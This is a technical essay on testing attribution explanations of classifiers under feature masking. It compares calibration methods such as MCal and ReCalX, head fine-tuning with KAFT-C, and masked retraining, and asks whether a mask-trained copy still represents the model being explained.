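
Write z for the m logits that a classifier with m classes gives to a masked input. MCal replaces them with:

R(z) = Wz + b

W is an m × m table of weights and b is a list of m constants, so each new logit is a weighted sum of the old ones plus a shift. This is called an affine map. To fit it, Sridhar and colleagues mask random features of each input x to get a copy x′, freeze the model f, and minimise:

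L(W, b) = E[ CE( R(f(x′)), Class(f(x)) ) ]

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and Class(f(x)) is the class the model predicts for the intact input. Like the surrogate in FastSHAP, MCal learns from the model's outputs rather than the true labels. But it uses only the predicted class, so an intact scan with a 0.51 probability of "tumor" gives the same training target as one with 0.99.

For a model with four classes, the map has 20 parameters, and Sridhar and colleagues report fits that took five seconds or less. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the map would have 1,001,000 parameters and could easily overfit a small sample. For such cases they suggest penalising the map's complexity or rescaling each logit separately.

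The loss is convex, meaning that it has no local minimum in which training could get stuck. For one masked input with target class c and corrected logits r = Wz + b, the loss is:

ln( Σ exp(r_k) ) − r_c

The sum runs over all classes k. The first term is convex in r and the second is linear. Since r is linear in W and b, the loss is convex in them too, and so is its average over inputs. Therefore, if training finds a minimum, no other affine map has a lower average loss.

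This guarantee is weaker than it looks because, when nothing is masked, the target is always the class with the highest logit, and multiplying all the logits by an ever larger number keeps lowering the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum, so the model's corrected confidence on intact inputs depends on when training stops. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both measured as drops from that confidence.

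Missingness bias varies with the share of features removed. A shift large enough to correct a mostly black scan would overcorrect one with a single black patch. Sridhar and colleagues therefore recommend fitting one map per masking rate and applying the map whose rate is closest to the input's. They use 16 rates for images, from 0/16 to 15/16, and ten for text and tables.

### A two-class example

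Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model labels 50 of 100 intact brain scans "tumor" and 50 "healthy". After masking, the "healthy" logit is always 0 and the "tumor" logit takes one of two values:

| "Tumor" logit after masking | Scans | Labeled "tumor" when intact | Probability of "tumor" before MCal | Probability after MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 50 | 40 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| −2.0 | 50 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

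The uncorrected model labels all 100 masked scans "healthy", a missingness bias of ln 2, or 0.69. The best correction gives each group a "tumor" probability equal to the share of its scans that the model labeled "tumor" before masking. An affine map can do this by multiplying the "tumor" logit by 1.85 and adding 2.31, which turns −0.5 into 1.39 and −2.0 into −1.39. This lowers the average loss from 0.70 to 0.50.

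The corrected model labels 50 masked scans "tumor" and 50 "healthy", so its missingness bias is zero. But 20 of its 100 predictions still differ from those for the intact scans, ten in each direction. Before the correction 50 differed, so MCal has helped, though much less than a bias of zero suggests.

### The comparison with retraining

Sridhar and colleagues tested three kinds of model on medical data: a vision transformer on images, Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on tables. To mask the inputs, they blackened image patches, replaced words with a placeholder, and replaced table entries with average values.

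For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on inputs in which every feature was missing with probability 0.5. They also tried each architecture's own way of handling gaps, such as blocking attention in the transformers. These are the missingness biases, averaged over masking rates:

| Dataset | Original model | Architecture's own handling | Retrained | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI (images) | 0.118 | 0.140 | 0.00067 | 0.00743 |
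| CheXpert (images) | 0.170 | 0.150 | 0.0267 | 0.00882 |
| BreakHis (images) | 0.187 | 0.154 | 0.0219 | 0.00429 |
| MedQA (text) | 0.161 | 0.0268 | 0.170 | 0.00094 |
| MedMCQA (text) | 0.189 | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.00901 |
| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.0814 | 0.00559 | 0.00501 |
| Breast Cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.00568 | 0.00002 |
| CTG (table) | 0.106 | 0.285 | 0.00661 | 0.00335 |

MCal beat retraining on seven of the eight datasets. Retraining was about 11 times better on brain scans but barely helped on the two language datasets, and on MedQA it left slightly more bias than before. A network with eight billion parameters can surely learn to adjust its scores for a few answer options, so the weak language results are probably due to this training run rather than to masked training in general.

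The comparison also favours MCal because it used a separate map for each masking rate, while a single retrained model was tested at every rate after training mostly on half-masked inputs. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that MCal with one map typically does worse than retraining. A fairer comparison would use a model trained on every masking rate, as in masked fine-tuning.

Another advantage comes from the constants in b. At the minimum of the loss, its slope with respect to each constant is zero, which gives:

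average corrected probability of class c = share of intact inputs that the model assigns to c

This holds for the data used to fit each map, at each masking rate. Missingness bias compares the same shares with the frequencies of predicted classes. These frequencies are close enough to the average probabilities that MCal nearly optimises the score it is tested on. Retraining does not force a match to the original model's class frequencies in this way.

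### Whether the bias is superficial

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a "superficial" artefact of the model's outputs, so retraining, which takes a lot of compute, is unnecessary. They add that the bias may be harder to correct in some kinds of model. Their main measure cannot show whether the bias is superficial, because it does not depend on whether individual predictions are right. On the multiple-choice datasets, the classes are answer options. A program that ignored the question and picked options at random, in the same proportions as the original model, would have a missingness bias of about zero.

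Accuracy is a better measure of the correction than class balance. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal kept accuracy comparable or improved it at every masking rate, so the correction did not just reassign predictions to balance the classes. But the bias almost disappeared while accuracy improved only somewhat or stayed comparable, so most of the errors on masked inputs must have another cause.

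Some missingness bias comes from missing evidence and needs no repair. MCal is trained to reproduce the model's prediction for the intact scan, even when the mask covers the whole tumor. If the masked logits contain no information about that prediction, the best map gives each class a probability equal to its overall share of the predictions. It then always predicts the most common class and shows a missingness bias, like the ideal classifier of reviews, although nothing is wrong with it. A low bias under heavy masking is therefore not necessarily a good sign.

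A result from Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, separates what an output correction can repair from what it can't. They define the predictive power of a set of features S as the fall in average cross-entropy loss when S is visible, compared with masking everything. For true labels Y and model outputs f_S, they prove that it equals:

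KL( P(Y) ‖ f_∅ ) + I( f_S ; Y ) − CalErr( f_S )

The first term is the distance between the true class frequencies and the output for a fully masked input. The second is the information about the label in the masked outputs. The third is the *calibration error*, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies. For example, a model is badly calibrated if only 60% of its predictions at 90% confidence are right. Correcting the outputs can remove the first and third terms. It cannot increase the second, because processing the outputs adds no information about the label, so the bias is superficial only if the masked outputs still contain the evidence.

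Decker and colleagues propose a more cautious correction, ReCalX. It divides all the logits by one number, the *temperature*, and fits a separate temperature to the true labels for each of ten masking levels. On ImageNet images with zeroed regions, it reduced a vision transformer's largest calibration error from 0.262 to 0.0078. A single temperature fitted to intact images raised the error to 0.306, which is more evidence that a correction should depend on the masking level.

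Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which class comes first. Decker and colleagues want this restriction because arbitrary changes to the outputs might distort the model that the tester is trying to explain. But it also means that ReCalX leaves missingness bias unchanged, so in the two-class example the classifier would still label every masked scan "healthy".

A direct check for either method is to unmask the inputs and count how many predictions change. *Could Collecting Missing Values During Inference Change the Prediction* defines a prediction's *hard confidence* as the probability that it will not change, and proposes an error measure for estimates of that probability. MCal would pass this check in the two-class example, because it is 80% confident in every masked prediction and 80% of those predictions match the prediction for the intact scan.

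### Explanations of the corrected model

Sridhar and colleagues also ran LIME and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, on the brain-scan model with and without MCal. Sufficiency was lower with MCal, which is better. Comprehensiveness was also lower, which normally counts against an explanation, but they interpret this as a sign that the corrected model is more robust to missing features.

This experiment used the corrected model both to produce the explanations and to score them. MCal trains the model to give a masked scan the same label as the intact one, which improves sufficiency no matter which patches the explanation picks. If the correction always restored the original output, every explanation, even a random one, would get a perfect sufficiency of zero. Both scores would also fall for any model whose output changed less under masking. Scoring a random ranking of patches on the corrected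 model would be a useful control.

Decker and colleagues used a more independent check, in which the corrected model did not score its own explanations. They ranked table columns by Shapley values, removed the top-ranked ones and retrained the model. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three columns raised the loss by 33% when the ranking came from the corrected model and by 24% when it came from the original. However, retraining measures the evidence in the data more than the model's reliance on those columns.

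The correction may also leave the order of features unchanged. In the two-class example, the map adjusts every "tumor" logit by the same rule, which keeps the masked scans in the same order. If blackening an irrelevant patch lowered the logit more than blackening part of the tumor, it would still do so after MCal, and leave-one-out would still rank the irrelevant patch higher. With more classes or less regular logits, the full table of weights can change the order, but it can use only the information in the logits.

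MCal needs only the logits, so it can be used on models whose weights are not public. Sridhar and colleagues applied it to one such model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, on selected MedQA questions. In one question, MCal raised the importance of "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of poisoning by one of the drugs in the answer options. They say that medical experts still need to judge such changes. Even if experts approve, an explanation that makes better medical sense isn't necessarily more faithful to the model.

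### How KAFT-C works

KAFT-C addresses the cost and distortions of ROAR. It is a cheaper form of keeping the top-ranked features and retraining, the repair that avoids ROAR's sign issue. KAFT, short for keep and fine-tune, continues training the explained model instead of starting from scratch. KAFT-C restricts the fine-tuning to the *classification head*, the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits:

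1. Compute attributions for a tenth of the training images and for the test images.
2. Keep the highest-ranked pixels of each image, for example the top 10%, and fill in the rest.
3. Freeze the hidden layers and fine-tune the head on the damaged training images.
4. Measure accuracy on the damaged test images. Higher is better.

Cai and colleagues reason that the hidden layers mainly extract features and the head makes the decision. If an attribution keeps the pixels the model relies on, the hidden layers should still extract useful features, and only the head has to adjust to the new context.

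Keeping features also helps with redundancy. In the earlier X-ray example, a faithful attribution fails ROAR but passes with KAFT-C, because KAFT-C keeps the left hospital tag that the model uses.

The reported 100-fold speed-up over keeping and retraining follows from using a tenth of the data for a tenth of the passes. In the small experiments, the original networks trained for 30, 80 and 300 passes and the head for ten passes on a tenth of the data, so the number of training images processed fell by factors of 30, 80 and 300. These figures don't include the time to compute attributions. A tester must also repeat the fine-tuning for every attribution method and removal level, whereas F-Fidelity needs only one fine-tuned copy.

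### Results for KAFT-C

Cai and colleagues compared the three versions on small image datasets. These are the accuracies, in percent, when they kept a tenth of the pixels, chosen either at random or by integrated gradients:

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Full retraining | KAFT | KAFT-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random | 78.62 | 55.95 | 32.87 |
| MNIST | Integrated gradients | 98.99 | 98.95 | 96.47 |
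| CIFAR-10 | Random | 63.34 | 42.17 | 19.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated gradients | 83.86 | 69.99 | 31.57 |
| STL10 | Random | 60.19 | 33.86 | 15.30 |
| STL10 | Integrated gradients | 71.99 | 42.57 | 36.26 |

Integrated gradients came first in every version, ahead of SmoothGrad and the plain gradient. Part of its lead may come from the test's design, because the test fills removed pixels with the same reference value that integrated gradients measures each pixel against.

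On ImageNet, the ranking depended heavily on the network. With a tenth of the pixels kept, integrated gradients reached 24.74% on a ResNet-50, compared with 12.98% for random pixels. On Swin-T, a type of vision transformer, it reached only 9.92%, compared with 8.01% for random pixels. A version of integrated gradients that adds noise along the path from the reference image had the best result on both networks, with 35.61% on the ResNet-50 and 42.92% on Swin-T.

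Cai and colleagues suggest that the collapse on Swin-T may occur because gradients are uninformative along most of the path or because interacting features cancel out. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², the gradient is zero all along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because x₁ equals x₂ there. Both features therefore get a score of zero, even though changing either one alone would change the output. Both explanations are plausible, and both place the fault in the attribution rather than the test.

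The result also depends on how many pixels are removed. On the ResNet-50, SmoothGrad scored higher than random pixels when a tenth of the pixels remained (18.08% vs. 12.98%) but lower when half remained (31.85% vs. 38.11%).

### What the frozen layers preserve

Freezing the hidden layers keeps the tested network much closer to the original than retraining does. The frozen layers can't learn to detect new patterns, such as the outline of a mask, which limits mask leakage. But the head can still use any pattern they already detect. For example, if the original network responds to a sunglasses-shaped hole as if it were sunglasses, the frozen layers will still respond that way, and the new head can use that response to predict the class.

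The new head can also start using features that the original head ignored. In the X-ray example, the hidden layers may well detect the right tag even though the original head gives it no weight. An attribution that wrongly marks only the right tag would then pass KAFT-C, because the new head would learn to use it. Passing the test therefore shows that the hidden layers extract useful information from the kept pixels, but not that the original classifier relied on them.

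A new head also cannot recover evidence that the hidden layers have lost. When Cai and colleagues kept a random tenth of the pixels, the ResNet-50 with a fine-tuned head reached 12.98% accuracy. In Hooker and colleagues' ROAR experiments, a fully retrained ResNet-50 reached 63.53% on images with the same fraction of pixels removed. The two studies used different training procedures, and more fine-tuning might improve the head's result, but CIFAR-10 results from a single study show the same pattern.

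This is also evidence that the effects of masking are not always superficial. MCal applies an affine map to the original logits, which are already an affine function of the last hidden layer's features. The result is another affine function of those features, so a new head could reproduce any correction that MCal can make at a given masking rate. If fine-tuning the head recovers so little on ImageNet, MCal is unlikely to recover much more there. MCal may still be enough for medical classifiers with few classes, where a general drift towards one label could account for more of the damage.

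## Whether the model trained on masks is still the model being explained

MCal leaves every weight of the explained network as it was, while ROAR trains a new network from scratch. The other methods lie between these extremes:

| Method | Who draws the training masks | Training target | Weights that change | Model tested | Check that masked inputs are in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | The explanation | True labels | All, from a random start | A new network for each explanation and removal level | None beyond masking training and test data alike |
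| EVAL-X | Chance | True labels | All, in a separate network | The evaluator | Comparison with separately trained models on artificial data |
| F-Fidelity | Chance, up to a tenth of the input | True labels | All, in a copy | The fine-tuned copy | Accuracy under random masking |
| Counterfactual Training | Chance, at four rates | True labels | All | The task model, if the developer deploys it | Accuracy on masked texts |
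| Masked fine-tuning | Chance, at every rate | True labels | All | The task model, if the developer deploys it | MaSF test, and accuracy on fully masked texts |
| Single-deletion score | Chance, at most one patch | True labels | All, in a copy | The fine-tuned copy | The same 17 masks in training and testing |
| MCal | Chance, one rate per map | The original model's predicted class | None, but adds an output map | The original network plus the map | Class frequencies and accuracy on masked inputs |
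| KAFT-C | The explanation | True labels | The output layer | The original hidden layers with a new output layer | Training and test data masked alike, for the output layer only |

The first six methods train on the true labels and let every weight change. Their training rewards correct answers on masked inputs but not reliance on the original model's features, so a network can classify masked inputs perfectly and still rely on different features.

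### How masked training can shift reliance

The simplest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always identical, like the hospital tag that appears in both corners of an X-ray. Let both equal z, which averages zero, and let the target be y = z. A linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The original model has weights (1, 0), so it predicts perfectly and uses only x₁.

Now suppose a tester retrains this model under squared loss and sets each copy to zero independently half the time. If z is scaled so that its average square is 1, the expected loss is:

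L = ¼ · [ (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + (1 − w₁)² + (1 − w₂)² + 1 ]

The four terms are the errors when both copies are visible, when only the first is, when only the second is, and when neither is. Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. The solution, (2/3, 2/3), is the unique minimum because the loss is strictly convex. The loss there is 1/3, compared with 1/2 for the original weights.

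Deleting the first copy removes all of the original model's output but only half of the new model's, which falls from 4z/3 to 2z/3. Deleting the second copy has no effect on the original model's output but again halves the new model's. A correct deletion test of the new model would therefore show that both copies matter equally, which is false of the original model.

The deletion test in this example was already accurate without masked training. Because the original model is linear, setting an input to zero removes exactly that input's weighted contribution, so the change in output measured how much the model relied on it. Masked training produced a different result because it changed the model.

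The new model's output on intact inputs is a third too large, because fixed weights that compensate for a missing copy are too large when both copies are present. Including intact inputs in training reduces this error. If half the inputs are left intact and the rest are masked as before, the best weights are (6/11, 6/11), and the output on intact inputs is only 9% too large. Deleting either copy still halves the output.

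A more flexible network could recognise when a copy is missing and output z whenever it sees at least one. That is the conditional-expectation solution that an ideal network learns from random masks, and it gives a third answer to the question of which copy matters:

| Model | Output lost without the first copy | Output lost without the second copy | Output lost without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, weights (1, 0) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
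| Linear, trained on masks | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Flexible, trained on masks | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The amount of training matters too. If gradient descent starts from (1, 0), the gap between the two weights shrinks gradually, so stopping early keeps the fine-tuned copy closer to the original but leaves it less adapted to masks.

### Input dropout as regularization

The same technique has a long history under the name *dropout*, where its purpose is to stop a model from fitting accidents of its training data. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, showed that randomly deleting input features has the effect of a penalty on the model's weights. In their version, each feature is deleted with probability δ, and the surviving features are divided by 1 − δ so that the average input stays the same. For the two identical features, this gives:

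L = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + δ/(1 − δ) · (w₁² + w₂²)

The first term is the error on intact inputs and the second is the penalty. With δ = ½, the minimum is at (1/3, 1/3). This is the earlier solution in different units, because the surviving features are now doubled.

The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) both give zero error on intact inputs, but the penalty is 1 for the first pair and ½ for the second. Dropout therefore favours spreading weight over redundant features, which is why the reliance shifts. For linear regression, dropout amounts to rescaling each feature to a common size and then applying ridge regression, a standard method that penalises squared weights.

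Wager and colleagues also show that the penalty doesn't depend on the labels, both in linear regression and in related models such as logistic regression. The tendency to spread weight therefore comes from the training method and isn't learned from the task.

Masked training doesn't always spread weight evenly, however. In logistic regression the penalty is approximately:

½ · δ/(1 − δ) · Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · xᵢⱼ² · wⱼ²

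Here i indexes the training examples, j indexes the features, and pᵢ is the predicted probability of the positive class. An example adds nothing to the penalty on a feature it lacks, and it adds little when its prediction is confident. A rare feature can therefore keep a large weight if the model's predictions are confident whenever the feature appears.

Wager and colleagues tested this with 50 informative features, each present in only 4% of examples, and 1,000 uninformative ones that were always present. On test examples that contained some of the informative features, a classifier trained with dropout was 73% accurate, and one trained with an ordinary penalty on squared weights was 66% accurate. Words in a text are mostly rare features like these. Masked training might therefore make a text classifier spread its reliance over redundant common words but still give a large weight to a rare,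 informative word such as "hematuria".

These formulas don't carry over directly to BERT or a ResNet. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) notes that dropout in networks with one hidden layer produces a different kind of penalty, and that there is still little theory of how dropout interacts with the usual training algorithm. For a deep network, a tester has to measure how far and in which direction reliance has shifted.

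Some researchers want this shift. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) warn against giving too much weight to any single feature, because a camera pixel may die and a word that once identified spam may disappear from new messages. They train a classifier to do as well as possible when an adversary removes up to a fixed number of features from each example, choosing the most damaging ones rather than random ones.

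If at most one of the two identical features can go missing, the weights that minimise the largest possible squared error are again (2/3, 2/3). An engineer would welcome this change because the classifier no longer fails when the first feature disappears, but an auditor who tested the new classifier in place of the old one would miss that weakness in the old one.

### What agreement between outputs can show

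The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) rely on different features but give the same output on intact inputs, so no amount of ordinary test data can distinguish them. The training problem is *underspecified*, meaning that the data don't determine which of several equally accurate models training will produce. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem.

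Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two networks are similar, even in their outputs. On intact images, the CIFAR-100 ResNet of Zheng and colleagues was 73.23% accurate and its fine-tuned copy was 73.10% accurate. With these accuracies, the two networks could agree on 99.87% of images if they made the same mistakes, but on only 46.33% if they never failed on the same image. Zheng and colleagues therefore also counted how often the predictions matched, and describe the agreement on intact images as high.

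A clear change in accuracy on intact inputs proves that fine-tuning has changed the model. One vision transformer's accuracy on intact CIFAR-100 images fell from 50.25% to 46.91% after fine-tuning, so at least 3.34% of its predictions must have changed. The accuracy of a model for detecting mechanical faults rose from 82.22% to 86.39%.

High agreement between two classifiers cannot prove that they use the same features. Suppose the two hospital tags match on 98% of X-rays, and one classifier uses only the left tag while another uses only the right. The classifiers agree on at least 98% of images even though they have no feature in common.

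Two networks could have similar attribution maps and still rely on quite different parts of an image. Zheng and colleagues and Hesse and colleagues both used Grad-CAM maps to compare networks. Zheng and colleagues compared a few maps by eye and saw similar regions with small differences in intensity. Such comparisons assume that Grad-CAM shows what a network relies on, which is what the deletion test is supposed to check. In Hesse and colleagues' own test, Grad-CAM predicted the order of the patches' effects only weakly.

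A tester can also compare the two models on masked inputs. If they agree there as well, the original model already handled masks and the tester didn't need the fine-tuned copy. If they disagree, the fine-tuning may have removed an arbitrary reaction to the masks or made the model rely on other features, and the amount of disagreement doesn't show which.

Inputs in which the redundant features conflict would be more informative. A tester could replace the left tag with that of another hospital and leave the right one alone. Every part of such an image resembles both networks' training data, so neither needs to have been trained on masks. The output of the linear model with weights (1, 0) would depend only on the left tag, while the output of one with (½, ½) would be halfway between the two. This only works for redundancies that the tester knows about, which is a serious limit with photographs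 and long texts.

### The dispute over model identity

Hase and colleagues would deploy the model trained on masks, so that the tested model is the deployed one. They think it would be a mistake to prefer an ordinary model because its explanations score better, since those scores come partly from how it happens to react to unfamiliar text.

For Madsen and colleagues, explanations are safe to use only if the analysed model is the same as the deployed one. Otherwise, people may come to trust an explanation of a model that nobody is using.

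One can object that training on masks replaces the question instead of answering it. A person whose loan application was rejected last year wants to know what last year's model relied on, and explaining a retrained model can't show that. A defender might reply that there was no special reason to prefer the ordinary model. If (1, 0) and (½, ½) fit the data equally well, training arrived at one rather than the other by accident, and a developer may as well pick the model that is easier to test. That is a good argument before deployment. But once the model has made decisions about people, they are owed an explanation that includes its accidental reliance on one feature.

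Hesse and colleagues concede that fine-tuning "could alter the model's behavior" and point to their similarity checks in response. They also suggest that the fine-tuned network is about as suitable for later tasks as the original. If a developer deployed the fine-tuned network, the deletion tests would be run on the deployed model itself rather than on a surrogate.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish between global and local decision boundaries. The global boundary is the overall division of inputs into classes, and the local boundary is how the model responds to small changes around one input. Their fine-tuning is meant to preserve the global boundary and smooth the local one. They found that a higher masking limit made the fine-tuned copies more robust but less like the original model.

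The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle the matter in favour of Zheng and colleagues. A deletion test measures how the output changes when features of one input are removed, and fine-tuning is designed to alter that local behaviour. They also cite the regularizing effect of dropout as a reason to expect the main boundaries to survive. The boundaries may well survive, but in the linear case the same effect spreads weight over redundant features.

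The two fine-tuning methods also differ in which network's explanation they score. In F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues compute the explanation for the original model but remove features from the fine-tuned copy's input. Hesse and colleagues compute the attributions for the fine-tuned network itself. With the duplicated feature, an attribution of (1, 0) is perfectly faithful to the original, but F-Fidelity would test it on a copy that might use both features equally. Hesse and colleagues' procedure would avoid this unfairness by explaining and testing the same network, but it would not directly evaluate explanations of the original.

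Balasubramanian and Feizi reject retraining more firmly. They describe ROAR's retrained network as "only a surrogate" that may not be very useful for interpretability, and add that retraining becomes infeasible when the test masks vary a lot in shape. Their criticism is weaker for a copy that starts from the original weights, but the linear example shows that it still applies.

Their own method, layer masking, does not change the weights. On intact images, the network computes exactly what it did before, so no one has to measure its agreement with the original. This is a considerable advantage over any fine-tuned copy.

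However, even with the same weights, the model's response to a deletion depends on how layer masking fills the gaps. The area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve, averaged over several ways of dividing up the photographs and ordering the removals, was 0.450 when layer masking used zeros and 0.560 when it used neighbouring values. Nobody trained the network to handle gaps, so its weights alone don't determine which way of filling them is right.

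Some independent evidence supports their choice. Balasubramanian and Feizi ran LIME on 512 photographs, hiding patches with black, with grey or by layer masking. They then greyed out the 20 patches that LIME scored highest and measured the network's accuracy, where lower is better. Accuracy was 70.1% when LIME had used black patches, 60.9% with grey ones and 33.4% with layer masking, even though the test's use of grey might have favoured LIME with grey patches. Layer masking evidently helped LIME find regions that the original network needed, without training the network on masks.

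### Tests with planted shortcuts

Researchers can plant artificial cues, called *shortcuts*, in training data to test both attribution methods and claims about what a model relies on. Madsen and colleagues mention experiments that Bastings and colleagues ran on text datasets in 2022, in which the results depended on both the model and the task. To learn how masked training affects reliance, one would train two models on the same altered data, one with masks and one without, and compare how much each uses the shortcut.

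How the experimenter measures this is important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two classes are equally common, a planted token indicates the right class 99% of the time, and the genuine wording does so 90% of the time, with independent errors. An ordinary model has learned to use only the token. A second model has learned the ideal probabilities from random masks. In the following table both cues initially point to the class "positive", and the figures are the probabilities of that class:

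| Model | Intact text | Token deleted | Token swapped for the negative one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, uses only the token | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Ideal, trained on random masks | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

Swapping the token lowers the ordinary model's confidence by 0.98 and the mask-trained model's by 0.92, so both models still follow the token when it contradicts the wording. Deleting it lowers their confidence by 0.49 and 0.10, which on its own would suggest that masked training removed most of the reliance on the shortcut.

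The discrepancy arises because the second model has learned to use the wording when the token is missing. This makes it more robust to deletion but doesn't make it give the wording more weight than the token when both are present. The swapped texts are also less strange than masked ones, since the two cues conflict in about 11% of the training examples. The 0.50 figure for the ordinary model is based on the assumption that the model reacts neutrally to a missing token. An experiment on shortcuts should therefore swap the planted cue as well as delete it.

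Globerson and Roweis ran a small experiment that comes close to this design. They generated examples with 20 features, using a rule for the label that gave the first feature a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of −2. They trained an ordinary support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) and their own version, which guards against the loss of any one feature, both on intact data. As they increased the probability of setting the first feature to zero at test time, the ordinary classifier's error rose, while the other's stayed roughly constant.

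Training for deletion clearly changed how much the classifier's performance dropped without its most important feature. The experiment used worst-case deletion instead of random masks. It also measured the effect only by deleting the feature, so by itself it can't show how the two classifiers would respond if that feature were present but misleading.

A fuller test would plant a single token and, separately, a pair of tokens that always appear together. An experimenter would train models with and without masks from the same starting weights, using several random seeds, and then swap each token separately. If the linear analysis applies, masked training should make the model rely more evenly on the two paired tokens. The experimenter could also check whether a deletion test on the masked model identifies the best attribution for the ordinary model, which a tester using a surrogate needs to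 know.

Madsen and colleagues object to altering the training data, but their objection matters less when the aim is to compare two training procedures. The size of the shift could still differ on real data.

### Which model to test

An audit of a model already in use must test the original weights. Suppose a hospital's X-ray classifier relies only on the left tag, and a software update removes that tag from new images. The classifier will fail, but a deletion test on a copy trained on masked images would not reveal this risk, because the copy can use the right tag instead. The auditor should use the removal operator that disturbs the original model least, with random deletions as a control, and can also check the result by swapping suspect features for other realistic values. A masked copy can still show that the right tag contains the same evidence, which may help the hospital fix the problem.

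A researcher who wants to rank attribution methods has more freedom to use a model trained on masks. The aim is to learn which methods tend to work on a certain kind of model, and a fine-tuned ResNet is as legitimate an example as an ordinary one, as long as each method explains the network it is tested on. The ranking may still depend on the masked training, as it did in Hesse and colleagues' test, where the top-ranked method changed. Someone choosing a method for ordinary networks should therefore give more weight to large differences between methods than to which one ranks first.

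Zheng and colleagues state a similar restriction for an ImageNet experiment. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on 5,000 images and tested explanations on 500 of them. GradCAM scored 0.112 for removing important pixels and the plain gradient scored 0.067 (higher is better). They say the fine-tuned network should be used only to compare explanation methods on that set of images. It would be a poor basis for judging how any other ResNet-18 reached a decision.

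A developer who is still building a model can avoid the surrogate problem by training with masks from the start and deploying that network. The developer should also train an ordinary version and compare the two on inputs whose features conflict, because masking may have changed which features the model relies on, for better or worse. Later updates have to include masks too, since fine-tuning without them may undo the model's learned treatment of masks as missing information.
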